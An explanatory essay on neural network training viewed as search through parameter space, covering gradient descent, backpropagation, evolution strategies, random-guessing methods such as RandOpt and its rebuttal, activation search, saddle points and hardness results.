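# Neural network training as a search through a large parameter space

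## Training as a search through possible weight settings

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, combines them with the weights, and outputs another list, such as a score for each label that might fit the photograph. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps until the outputs are close to the correct ones on a large collection of examples. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the large language models behind chatbots are all trained this way.

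Training is a kind of optimisation, and it can be described as a search through the possible settings of the weights for one that does the task well. It routinely succeeds on tasks with little in common, even though there are far too many settings for any computer to try more than a tiny fraction of them. On the optimisation view, it succeeds because several kinds of structure, none specific to one task, rule out most of the possible settings or make it possible to move among them with little computation.

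### The parts of the search

Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains the set-up with a network of only ten weights. The network takes three numbers as input. Six of the weights combine them into two weighted sums, and each sum passes through a simple non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The two results, called hidden units, go through the same steps with the remaining four weights to produce two output numbers. The number of units, their arrangement in layers and the order of operations make up the architecture, which stays fixed throughout training but leaves the values of the weights open. Each setting of all ten weights determines one function from inputs to outputs, and different settings usually give different functions.

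Parameter space is the set of all possible combinations of weight values. It has one dimension per weight, so a network with ten weights has a ten-dimensional parameter space. The largest networks in regular use in 2021, when Cotra wrote, had hundreds of billions of weights.

Write θ for a complete list of weights and f_θ for the function the network computes with them. The training data are n examples, each an input xᵢ paired with its correct output yᵢ. (For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is the word that comes next.) A rule ℓ scores the error on one example, for instance as the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. Training then means choosing θ to minimise the loss, the average error over the data:

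L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Only the parameters θ vary during training. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss L(θ) as a height above each point of parameter space, and training is a way to move downhill on it.

The usual way down is gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight at once, a small step against its entry:

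θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single weight w that outputs w·x, and two examples, in which an input of 1 should give 2 and an input of 2 should give 4. With squared error the loss comes to 2.5(w − 2)² and its gradient to 5(w − 2). From w = 0, with η = 0.1, the first step leads to 1, the next to 1.5 and the one after that to 1.75, so each step halves the distance to the right answer, 2. At no point does the procedure try out rival values of w and compare them.

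On a large data set the exact gradient is slow to compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small sample of examples. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, or other feedback, into changes to the weights. Examples include SGD and Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. Blind search, such as random guessing, uses no gradients, only the scores of settings it has tried.

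The search is meant to find weights that generalise, meaning that the network performs well on examples that played no part in training, and a low training loss does not guarantee this. Mitchell (1997), in the textbook chapter *Artificial Neural Networks*, plots the error on training examples and on a separate set of examples for two robot perception tasks. The training error fell steadily, but the error on the separate set fell at first and then rose, because the weights had started to fit quirks of the training examples. The problem is greater in larger networks, which usually have more weights than they need to fit their data. As Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko observe in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), countless settings then bring the training loss to zero, and only some of them generalise. A setting that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution, and whatever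 makes training arrive at one interpolating solution rather than another is its inductive bias.

### Counting the settings

Pakman and colleagues worked with a small network whose possible weight settings can be counted, because each weight is either +1 or −1. The network sorts greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, showing either handwritten digits or items of clothing, into ten categories. It has 54 weights in a first layer of small image filters, 75,264 in the next layer and 640 in the last, for a total of 75,958. Each extra weight doubles the number of settings, so there are 2^75,958 of them, or about 10^22,866. By comparison, the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms.

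Faster machines would not make it possible to try every setting. In these experiments, each graphics processor tested about 1.5 million settings an hour, scoring every one on the full sets of training and test images. At that rate, one processor could test about 13 billion settings in a year, enough to cover every combination of 33 weights. A million processors could cover 53 weights in a year and 83 in a billion years, which would still leave 75,875 weights. Each added weight doubles the number of settings, so doubling the world's stock of computers would make room for only one more weight. This assumes each weight has two possible values, but a weight stored in 16 bits can have up to 65,536. In a workable search, the amount of computation must grow as some modest power of the number of weights. Gradient steps satisfy this because the computation per step grows roughly in proportion to the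 number of weights.

The count overstates the difficulty in one way, because different settings can give the same solution. In the ten-weight network, exchanging the two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the outputs unchanged. So does doubling the three weights leading into one hidden unit and halving the two leading out of it. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, formally define the relation between settings and functions. If Θ is the set of allowed parameter settings and F the set of functions the architecture can express, the parameter-function map is the rule M: Θ → F with M(θ) = f_θ, where f_θ is the function the network computes with setting θ. The map matters for any algorithm that searches parameter space, because the algorithm moves among settings while users care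 only about functions.

Such a map can be very lopsided, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to count completely. Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, another chapter of the same textbook, considers the task of learning which days Aldo enjoys his water sport from six attributes of the day, such as sky and wind. For each attribute, a description requires a particular value, accepts any value, or accepts none. There are 5,120 possible descriptions but only 973 different rules, because any description that accepts no value for at least one attribute rejects every day. The rule "never" therefore takes up 4,148 of the descriptions, and a description drawn at random would express it about four times in five. No neural network works quite like this, but some functions may likewise occupy far more of a network's parameter space than others.

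A search that guesses at random takes 1/p guesses on average, where p is the share of settings that work, however many settings there are in total. The largest training sets in Pakman and colleagues' experiments held 600 images in ten equally common categories. Randomly chosen labels would match all 600 about once in 10^600 attempts, which is far more often than one in 10^22,866 but still too rare for random guessing to be practical. Random settings of a network would do better than random labels only to the extent that the parameter-function map favours functions that fit.

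### Where the view comes from

The idea of intelligence as search dates to the early decades of artificial intelligence, and especially to two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they said that stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. The number of candidates makes this difficult, because a search D steps deep with B possibilities at each step has B^D branches. They warned against relying on fast computers to make up for a generator that isn't selective.

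Order in the space can help. Newell and Simon argued that if solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, with no information that would let any generator beat a random one, no system could show more intelligence than another in finding them, though one might have better luck. Intelligence, in their view, needs a space with a pattern the system can detect and a generator that behaves differently according to what the system has detected. Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could guess values of X and test each, or one could subtract CX from both sides, then B, then divide by A − C, and reach the answer without any wrong steps. Gradient descent looks more like the second procedure, in that each step follows from the last and the search never branches, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

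Newell and Simon thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play chess well, but Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that the methods that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. A chess program could win without following every line of play to the end of the game, so exponential growth alone does not make a problem unsolvable. Training also explores only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings, and it is unclear why that is enough.

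The step from problem solving to learning came soon after the lecture. *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem* (Mitchell, 1979) treated forming a general description from examples as a search through possible descriptions, and compared learning programs by their search strategies and computational cost. For Aldo's water sport, the useful order runs from specific rules to general ones. An algorithm can start with the strictest rule, loosen it only as far as each new positive example requires, and reach its answer after four days of data without listing the 973 rules. Neural networks have a different kind of order, because their parameter space is continuous and the error varies smoothly across it. In *Artificial Neural Networks*, Mitchell identifies the resulting gradient as the structure that organises the search.

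Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward), is often quoted on this subject because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. He uses this to argue for general methods over built-in human knowledge. The essay treats search and learning as separate methods that are alike in using massive computation, and by search it mostly means looking ahead through the moves of a game. The idea that learning is itself a search owes more to Mitchell.

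### What the view claims, and two things it does not

The optimisation view holds that lowering L(θ) works because the space of weight settings has order that an optimiser can exploit, and that much the same order serves for images, text and games. This goes beyond saying that training lowers L(θ) step by step, which is true by construction and explains nothing. Evidence that success depends on knowledge designers put in separately for each task would count against this account.

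The optimiser does the searching, and it stops when training stops, so describing training as a search does not imply that the trained network searches when it runs. Cotra's simplest case of machine learning is a tournament in which every possible strategy for noughts and crosses plays every other. This is an exhaustive search, but the winning strategy could be a plain table of replies that involves no looking ahead. A trained image classifier of the kind described above likewise runs through one fixed series of operations per image, without generating or comparing candidates. Some networks may well search internally, but whether a given network does so depends on the function that training found, and cannot be inferred from the method used to find it.

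The view also doesn't imply that the network wants a low loss. The loss is a number that the optimiser uses to change the weights. It is not among the inputs of f_θ, and it need not be computed again after training. Mitchell points out that training examples constrain only a network's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings, and gives the example of a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. It had to reproduce its input, which was always a single 1 among seven 0s. After 5,000 passes through the eight possible examples, the values of the hidden units, when rounded, gave a different three-digit binary code for each example, although the examples didn't specify any code for the hidden units. By symmetry, any of the 40,320 ways of assigning the eight codes to the eight examples could have achieved the same loss. If the loss leaves this much undecided in a network with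 a few dozen weights, it is a poor guide to what a large network represents, let alone to what, if anything, it aims at.

### Where the useful order might lie

Several kinds of structure could narrow the search, but how much each contributes still has to be explained. The gradient gives a direction for every weight at once, and the open question is how much computation this saves over blind guessing. The loss landscape could trap a procedure that only goes downhill, so it matters how often that happens and which solutions become unreachable. The architecture fixes which functions are available, which raises the question of how much knowledge about the task it has to contain. Some functions may take up far more of parameter space than others, and if those are also the simple ones, volume alone might account for a good part of generalisation. The optimiser may favour some solutions that fit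 the training data exactly over others, or it may just land where most of the volume is. Every training example rules out the weight settings that get it wrong, so how much the other factors matter may depend on the number of examples.

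## Gradient steps compared with blind guessing

How much computation the gradient saves depends on how much is needed to calculate it and on how far a search could get without it. Since 2025, several groups have improved large language models by adding random numbers to the weights and keeping what worked. Simple estimates that the saving is enormous and that guessing has no chance in a network with billions of weights must therefore leave something out.

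### What a gradient costs

The most direct way to find out how the loss depends on a weight is to change that weight slightly and run the network again. Doing this for every weight is called the method of finite differences. For n weights, it takes n + 1 evaluations of the loss, one at the current setting and one for each altered weight. A network with a billion weights would need a billion and one evaluations before the first training step.

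Backpropagation finds the same n slopes with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. For example, a network with two weights in a row multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. If x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and the correct output is 5, the forward pass gives h = 2, y = 6 and a squared error of 1. The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope for y is 2(y − 5) = 2. Because y = w₂h, the slope for w₂ is 2 × h = 4 and the slope for h is 2 × w₂ = 6. Because h = w₁x, the slope for w₁ is 6 × x = 6. The slopes for both weights depend on the slope for y, which the backward pass computes once. In a deep network, the backward pass reuses the slopes at each layer for all the weights in earlier layers, so the whole gradient takes only a small multiple of the computation for one evaluation.

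Computing all n slopes takes about three times as much arithmetic as a single evaluation, however large n is. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a forward pass through a language model with P weights takes about 2PL arithmetic operations on a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words), and a backward pass about 4PL. The backward pass takes twice as many because each layer needs two multiplications, one for the slopes of its own weights and one for the slopes it passes to the previous layer. With a billion weights, finite differences would take more than 300 million times as much arithmetic as the two passes together.

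To get this saving, the computer has to hold the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass uses them, and each step from the weights to the loss has to have a slope. If a language model earns a point only when its final answer is right, there is no slope to propagate back, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the answer unchanged. Blind search needs only the score, so it has the best chance of competing with gradient steps in cases like this.

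### How far a random step goes

A blind searcher can avoid measuring n slopes by taking a small step in a random direction and keeping it if the loss falls. On an evenly sloping surface, half of all directions lead downhill in any number of dimensions, but when n is large, nearly all of them lead downhill only very slightly. A step of length s changes the loss by s‖g‖ cos φ, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, or the steepness of the slope, and φ is the angle between the step and the gradient. The factor cos φ is the component of the step's direction along the gradient. In a direction of length 1, the squares of the n components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical component has a size of about 1/√n. More exactly, the average size of cos φ is close to √(2/(πn)). For n = 10⁹ this is about 0.000025, so a random step that goes downhill lowers the loss on average by about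 one forty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

A cruder estimate gives 1/n. Suppose only one of the n axes leads downhill, and the searcher moves one unit along each in turn. Then only one of the n units traveled is useful. Moving along all the axes at once is better, because one unit along the diagonal covers 1/√n of a unit along the downhill axis. With a hundred axes, that raises the useful share from 1% to 10%.

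The 1/√n figure assumes a constant slope, but loss landscapes curve. A random step is nearly all at right angles to the gradient, and in a bowl-shaped valley that sideways movement raises the loss. If the loss curves equally in every direction and each method uses its best possible step length, the random step has to be much shorter than the gradient step. It then lowers the loss by cos² φ times as much, where φ is its angle to the gradient, and this factor averages 1/n. In such a bowl with a billion dimensions, matching one gradient step would take about a billion random ones, which is no better than estimating the gradient by finite differences.

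The result is very different if most directions are flat. Suppose the loss curves equally in r directions and is constant in the other n − r. Moving in a flat direction doesn't change the loss, so the random step can be longer, and its average drop rises to 1/r of the gradient step's, regardless of the number of weights. If r is 100, about 100 random steps of well-chosen length reduce the loss as much as one gradient step. Whether blind search in a large network is hopeless or merely slow therefore depends on how many directions affect the loss, which can't be determined from the number of weights.

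### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, combine many random steps into one. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version. In each round they made N copies of a model and added noise σεᵢ to copy i, where εᵢ holds an independent random number for every weight and σ sets the size. They scored each copy on the task and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With Rᵢ as the rescaled score, the update was

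θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the step size. Noise that helped enters with a positive sign and noise that hurt with a negative one. Averaged over an unlimited number of copies, the sum points along the gradient of the score, smoothed over nearby settings.

An update estimated from only a few randomly perturbed copies of a network hardly follows the gradient. On a smooth slope, the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is about √(N/n), where N is the number of copies and n is the much larger number of parameters. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. For a million parameters, that gives a cosine of 0.1, so the update is a rough but usable guide. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 on models with up to eight billion parameters. Even for one billion, the cosine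 is only 0.00017, and almost all of the update is noise perpendicular to the gradient. They also cite a 2019 theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the difficulty of exploring parameter space grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The models had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which gradient descent teaches a model to predict text. The experiment tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods in which the model samples answers and backpropagation makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Every method had the same number of evaluations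 on training questions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with GRPO sampling 30 answers per question.

| Model (billions of weights) | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
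| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies scored higher than PPO and GRPO on all seven models, using the same settings for every run, while PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each model. In most cases, evolution strategies also matched the reinforcement learning score with less than a fifth of the evaluations. In a second task, which rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Evolution strategies did not cause this problem, even without the penalty.

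The Countdown reward has no slope, so PPO and GRPO have to estimate one by sampling answers. They are guessing too, so these results don't compare blind search with an exact gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where the guessing happens. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, so the noise builds up over a long answer, whereas a copy with altered weights answers deterministically and involves just one random draw. On next-token prediction, where the loss does have a slope, backpropagation would keep the whole advantage worked out above. All these runs also started from weights found by gradient descent.

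### Flat directions and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues leave open how 30 guesses can be enough to tune billions of weights, but they suspect that few directions matter in a pretrained model, as in the case above where r is small. Malladi and colleagues had already fine-tuned language models this way in 2023 with MeZO, which estimates its steps from forward passes alone. Qiu and colleagues say that MeZO saved a great deal of memory but performed no better than competing methods.

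Evidence that few directions matter goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to know why ordinary gradient descent can tune hundreds of millions of weights on only hundreds or thousands of examples. They kept the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and wrote the new weights as θ₀ + Pz, where z is a short list of adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. If tuning z works about as well as tuning every weight, the length of z measures how many dimensions the task needs. That number was very low for common pretrained models. Gan and Isola cite a more extreme case from 2026, in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters.

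A small random subspace can work only if good settings are spread widely, because a random slice through parameter space would almost always miss an isolated point. This matches the arithmetic for flat directions. *CurvZO* (2026), a blind fine-tuning method, relies on the related observation that curvature in language models varies greatly from weight to weight. It directs most of its random changes to the tiny subset of weights with high curvature. This explanation is plausible, but neither the arithmetic nor *CurvZO* gives a value of r for Countdown.

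Flatness depends on the task, so a direction that makes no difference to number puzzles may still matter for something else. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained the model with GRPO instead.

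After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the model's weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their old values, while evolution strategies changed weights throughout the network. This fits the geometry, since the updates from evolution strategies are almost entirely sideways noise. Noise in directions that barely affect the Countdown score accumulates because training on that score doesn't correct it.

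*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning damages a model's safety training, includes a theorem that helps show why distance matters. For a random move near a trained setting, the expected harm to an existing ability is proportional to the average curvature over all n directions, which is tiny if only a few directions are curved. But the expected harm also grows with the square of the distance, so a random move a thousand times as long does a million times the damage on average. The paper also shows that real fine-tuning departs systematically from this random model, so short updates are not automatically safe.

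Abdi and colleagues also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about the scores. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks and two small models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, usually by three or four points. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight model, evolution strategies scored 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% and 14.8%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how well GRPO can do. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain it. The claim that evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning is doubtful, but both groups found that a population of 30 can train a model with more than a billion weights to a competitive score, which the simple arithmetic seemed to rule out.

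### Guessing whole settings

Evolution strategies take hundreds of steps, each starting where the last one ended. Random guessing takes no steps and has a much worse reputation. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found in 2001 that random guessing solved some of the benchmark problems then used for neural networks, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. They wrote that the method "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". Gan and Isola quote this line at the start of their paper and argue that it no longer holds for models with good pretraining.

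They define the solution density around a setting θ as the chance that a random change improves the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task, and ε adds to each weight an independent random number with standard deviation σ, which was 0.001 in these measurements. The measurements covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and density rose with model size for several values of m. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, none of 500 random changes to the smallest model matched or beat the original, while 64% did for the largest model. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

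A share of 60% is not very remarkable, because those figures use a margin of zero and half of all small steps on any smooth slope lead upward. The low figures for small models are more informative, because they mean that almost any random change did damage. This damage faded as the models grew. Gan and Isola call the neighbourhood of a large pretrained model a thicket because the good settings in it are dense and varied. Across seven tasks, changes that improved performance on one task often hurt it on another, and this specialisation increased with model size.

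RandOpt exploits the thicket by making N random changes to the pretrained weights and scoring each altered model on a small training set (200 examples for most tasks). It keeps the best K models and answers each new question by a vote among them. It uses no gradient, and no guess depends on an earlier one. With N = 5,000, K = 50 and the same amount of training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most of the paper's comparisons. It raised the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%, while PPO and GRPO left it at about 10%. RandOpt did worse in other comparisons. On short programming problems, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 base model reached 40.5% with RandOpt and 58.5% with GRPO.

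RandOpt's results depend heavily on voting. In these comparisons it combined 50 answers per question, whereas PPO and GRPO gave one, and RandOpt's single best model did far less well than the combined vote. When Gan and Isola added voting to PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3. PPO without voting had scored 69%, and RandOpt reached 85%. Gan and Isola also found that, of the 86.7% a 3-billion-weight model reached with RandOpt on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

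RandOpt needs a pretrained network. With fresh random weights, it stayed near zero at every size tested. A small experiment suggests what pretraining contributes. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then tried 1,000 random changes to see if any would make it continue a straight line. Without pretraining, none came close. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some of the altered networks continued the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, and guessing did not improve it. Guessing worked when gradient descent had already taught the network several behaviours and guessing only had to select among them.

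### The same gains with frozen weights

If RandOpt mainly chooses among behaviours the model already has, it may not need to change the weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026). They reproduced the gains, then limited the random changes to smaller and smaller parts of the network. Changing only one component of OLMo 3's first layer block recovered at least 85% of the Countdown gain.

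Finally, Dufour and colleagues froze the whole network. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each variant added its own random list of numbers to these logits, using the same list at every step and for every question, and then picked the highest-scoring token. One variant might always slightly favour some words over others. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

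On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing all the weights, also with 1,000 guesses and 50 voters, gave 74.7%, but the advantage was not general. With 5,000 guesses, changing the weights reached 80.7%. When Dufour and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 guesses for each method, they found no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. The two methods are about equally good, which shows that the gains do not depend on finding better weights.

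Several tests point to the vote as the main source of the improvement. On held-out Countdown questions, the original model solved 67.7%, randomly altered models averaged 69.4%, and those that had passed selection averaged 69.7%. A vote over 50 selected models scored about 91% on the full test. The best single model had gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones, so most of its apparent improvement was luck. The selected changes also didn't point in similar directions, which one might expect if they had found a common region of good weights. Sampling 50 answers from the unaltered model with some randomness and taking the most common one scored 77.7% on MATH-500, above the 74.7% for altered weights at the smaller budget.

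Selection matters for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 24.9% with plain sampling and voting, to 33.2% with altered weights and to 40.4% with altered logits. A fixed change to the weights or logits can be selected using the training questions because it will act in the same way on new ones, whereas plain sampling makes new random choices each time and so leaves nothing to select.

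Dufour and colleagues also explain why changing the weights has nearly the same effect as changing the outputs. When a weight change is small enough, the logits shift in proportion to it, so changing the weights indirectly changes the logits. At σ = 0.001, this linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the altered model chose a different token. At σ = 0.006, it reproduced only 25.3%.

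Part of the density claim survives. Dufour and colleagues do not dispute that large pretrained models tolerate random changes that would ruin small ones, and their own figures show randomly altered models doing slightly better than the original on Countdown. They tested models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion. The evidence no longer supports the step from density to expertise, the idea that RandOpt succeeds because specialists with much better weights lie close to the original model. RandOpt's scores are therefore weak evidence of how easily blind guessing finds good weights. The rebuttal does not apply to evolution strategies, which end with a single setting of the weights and answer without a vote. Their gains still need an explanation, such as the one from flat directions.

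### Searching over activations

Blind search might also do better in a smaller space. Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, searched over a network's activations, the numbers its layers output for a given input. Their image classifiers had three blocks of layers. For each image, the first block outputs 57,600 numbers and the third outputs 2,304.

The search runs separately for each training image. It starts from 240 noisy versions of the first block's output in an untrained network, runs each through the remaining layers and scores it by the probability the network gives the correct label. It keeps the best 20 and makes 220 new candidates by averaging pairs of them and adding noise. After 300 rounds, it fixes the best version and moves on to the next block. Gradient descent then trains a network to produce the activations found for each image,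 with only the last layer trained to classify.

The resulting networks were nearly as accurate as networks trained the usual way, with SGD. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, they classified 88.3% of new images correctly, compared with 89.1% for SGD. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figures were 61.6% and 62.3%. When both methods also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the gap widened to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 for the better of two versions of the search. The new network needed three times as many layers per block as the one used in the search to fit the activations at all.

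This makes blind search easier because there are fewer numbers to guess and each guess has to suit only one image with a known label, whereas a setting of the weights has to suit all of them. Even so, the published settings imply about 112,000 partial forward passes per training image, while ninety rounds of ordinary gradient training take about as much computation as 270 full passes per image. The search also cannot classify a new image, because it needs the label to score its candidates. Gradient descent still had to find one setting of the weights that works for every image, including images outside the training set.

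Vegesna and Dahal wanted more variety than gradient descent offers, not to save computation. Each run of gradient descent follows the slope from one starting point to one solution. They found activations very different from those of networks trained with SGD, and separate searches on the same image produced different activations. They leave open whether training on different activations would also produce networks that differ in useful ways.

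## Where gradient search gets stuck and what it cannot find

Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero, whether or not the loss there is low. Large networks seldom seem to get stuck at these points, which researchers long regarded as the main danger in training neural networks. The most popular explanation for this is weak, and some of the better ones apply equally to tasks that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable time.

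### Minima, saddles and flat saddles

At a stationary point, every entry of the gradient is zero. The function

f(x, y) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + y² + 32

has three such points. Its slope is 12x(x − 1)(x + 2) in the x direction and 2y in the y direction, so both vanish at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the heights are 0, 32 and 27. The point (1, 0) is a local minimum, because no point near it is lower. With small steps, gradient descent from any positive x ends there and never reaches the global minimum, the lowest point of all, at (−2, 0).

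The point (0, 0) is a saddle point, where the surface falls away along the x axis and rises along the y axis. Recht (2016), in *What's so hard about optimizing deep networks?*, shows why gradient descent rarely gets stuck at this kind of saddle. On the simpler saddle ½(x² − y²), with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1, so a run that starts with y = 0.001 reaches y = 1 in 73 steps. Only a run that starts with y exactly zero converges to the saddle point. In any number of dimensions, a single direction of downward curvature is enough to carry almost every run away.

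A degenerate saddle has no direction of downward curvature, and the surface falls only in proportion to some higher power of the distance. On the surface ½x² − ¼y⁴, for example, each step now adds 0.1 × y³ to y with the same step size. From y = 0.001, the first step adds one ten-billionth, and reaching y = 1 takes about five million steps. The order of a saddle measures this flatness. At a saddle of order p, a move of length d can lower the loss by at most a constant times d^(p+1), so an ordinary saddle has order 1 and this one has order 3.

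### The worst case

Even for a tiny network, finding the best weights can be intractable. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights reproduce the labels of a given list of examples. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method, including the travelling salesman problem.

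Their proof encodes a puzzle in the training data. The puzzle is to divide some items into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The inputs 100, 010 and 001 represent the items and get negative labels. The origin, 000, and the inputs representing the subsets, 110 and 011, get positive labels. Each hidden unit draws a straight boundary that separates some of the negative points from the origin, and the items those points represent form one group. A boundary that separates both 100 and 010 from the origin must also separate 110 from it. But 110 has a positive label, so items 1 and 2 cannot share a group. Weights that fit the data therefore give a solution to the puzzle, here {2} and {1, 3}. Six further examples rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the two boundaries.

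Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that finding weights that bring the total error below a threshold is, in general, exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect that to be harder than any NP-complete problem.

Both theorems describe the worst case. They imply that every training algorithm does badly on some sets of examples, but those sets may not resemble photographs or text. Both theorems also assume a network fixed in advance, and Blum and Rivest show that a different design can remove the difficulty. In one version of their network, the output is positive when exactly one hidden unit is on. The sign of the product of two weighted sums expresses the same rule. Multiplied out, that product is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a single unit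 that receives all those pairwise products as extra inputs can fit the same data, and standard methods find its weights quickly.

### Upward curvature in every direction

Many people attribute the success of gradient descent to the number of dimensions. At a local minimum the surface must curve upward in every direction, and a large network has a great many directions. *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2020 blog post that calls such a coincidence "vanishingly unlikely" for the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. *LDL 2 Nonconvex Optimization*, a post on the same forum, calculates that if each of 10,000 directions at a stationary point is equally likely to curve up or down, the chance that all of them curve up is 0.5^10,000, or about 1 in 10^3,010.

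This treats the curvatures as independent coin flips, and the post warns that they usually aren't independent. One reader replied that a problem with nominally 10,000 parameters had plenty of local minima, partly because the parameters came in clusters that had to be large or small together. A more serious objection in the replies is that gradient descent runs downhill until it can go no further, rather than picking stationary points at random, so it can end in a minimum even if minima are extremely rare among stationary points.

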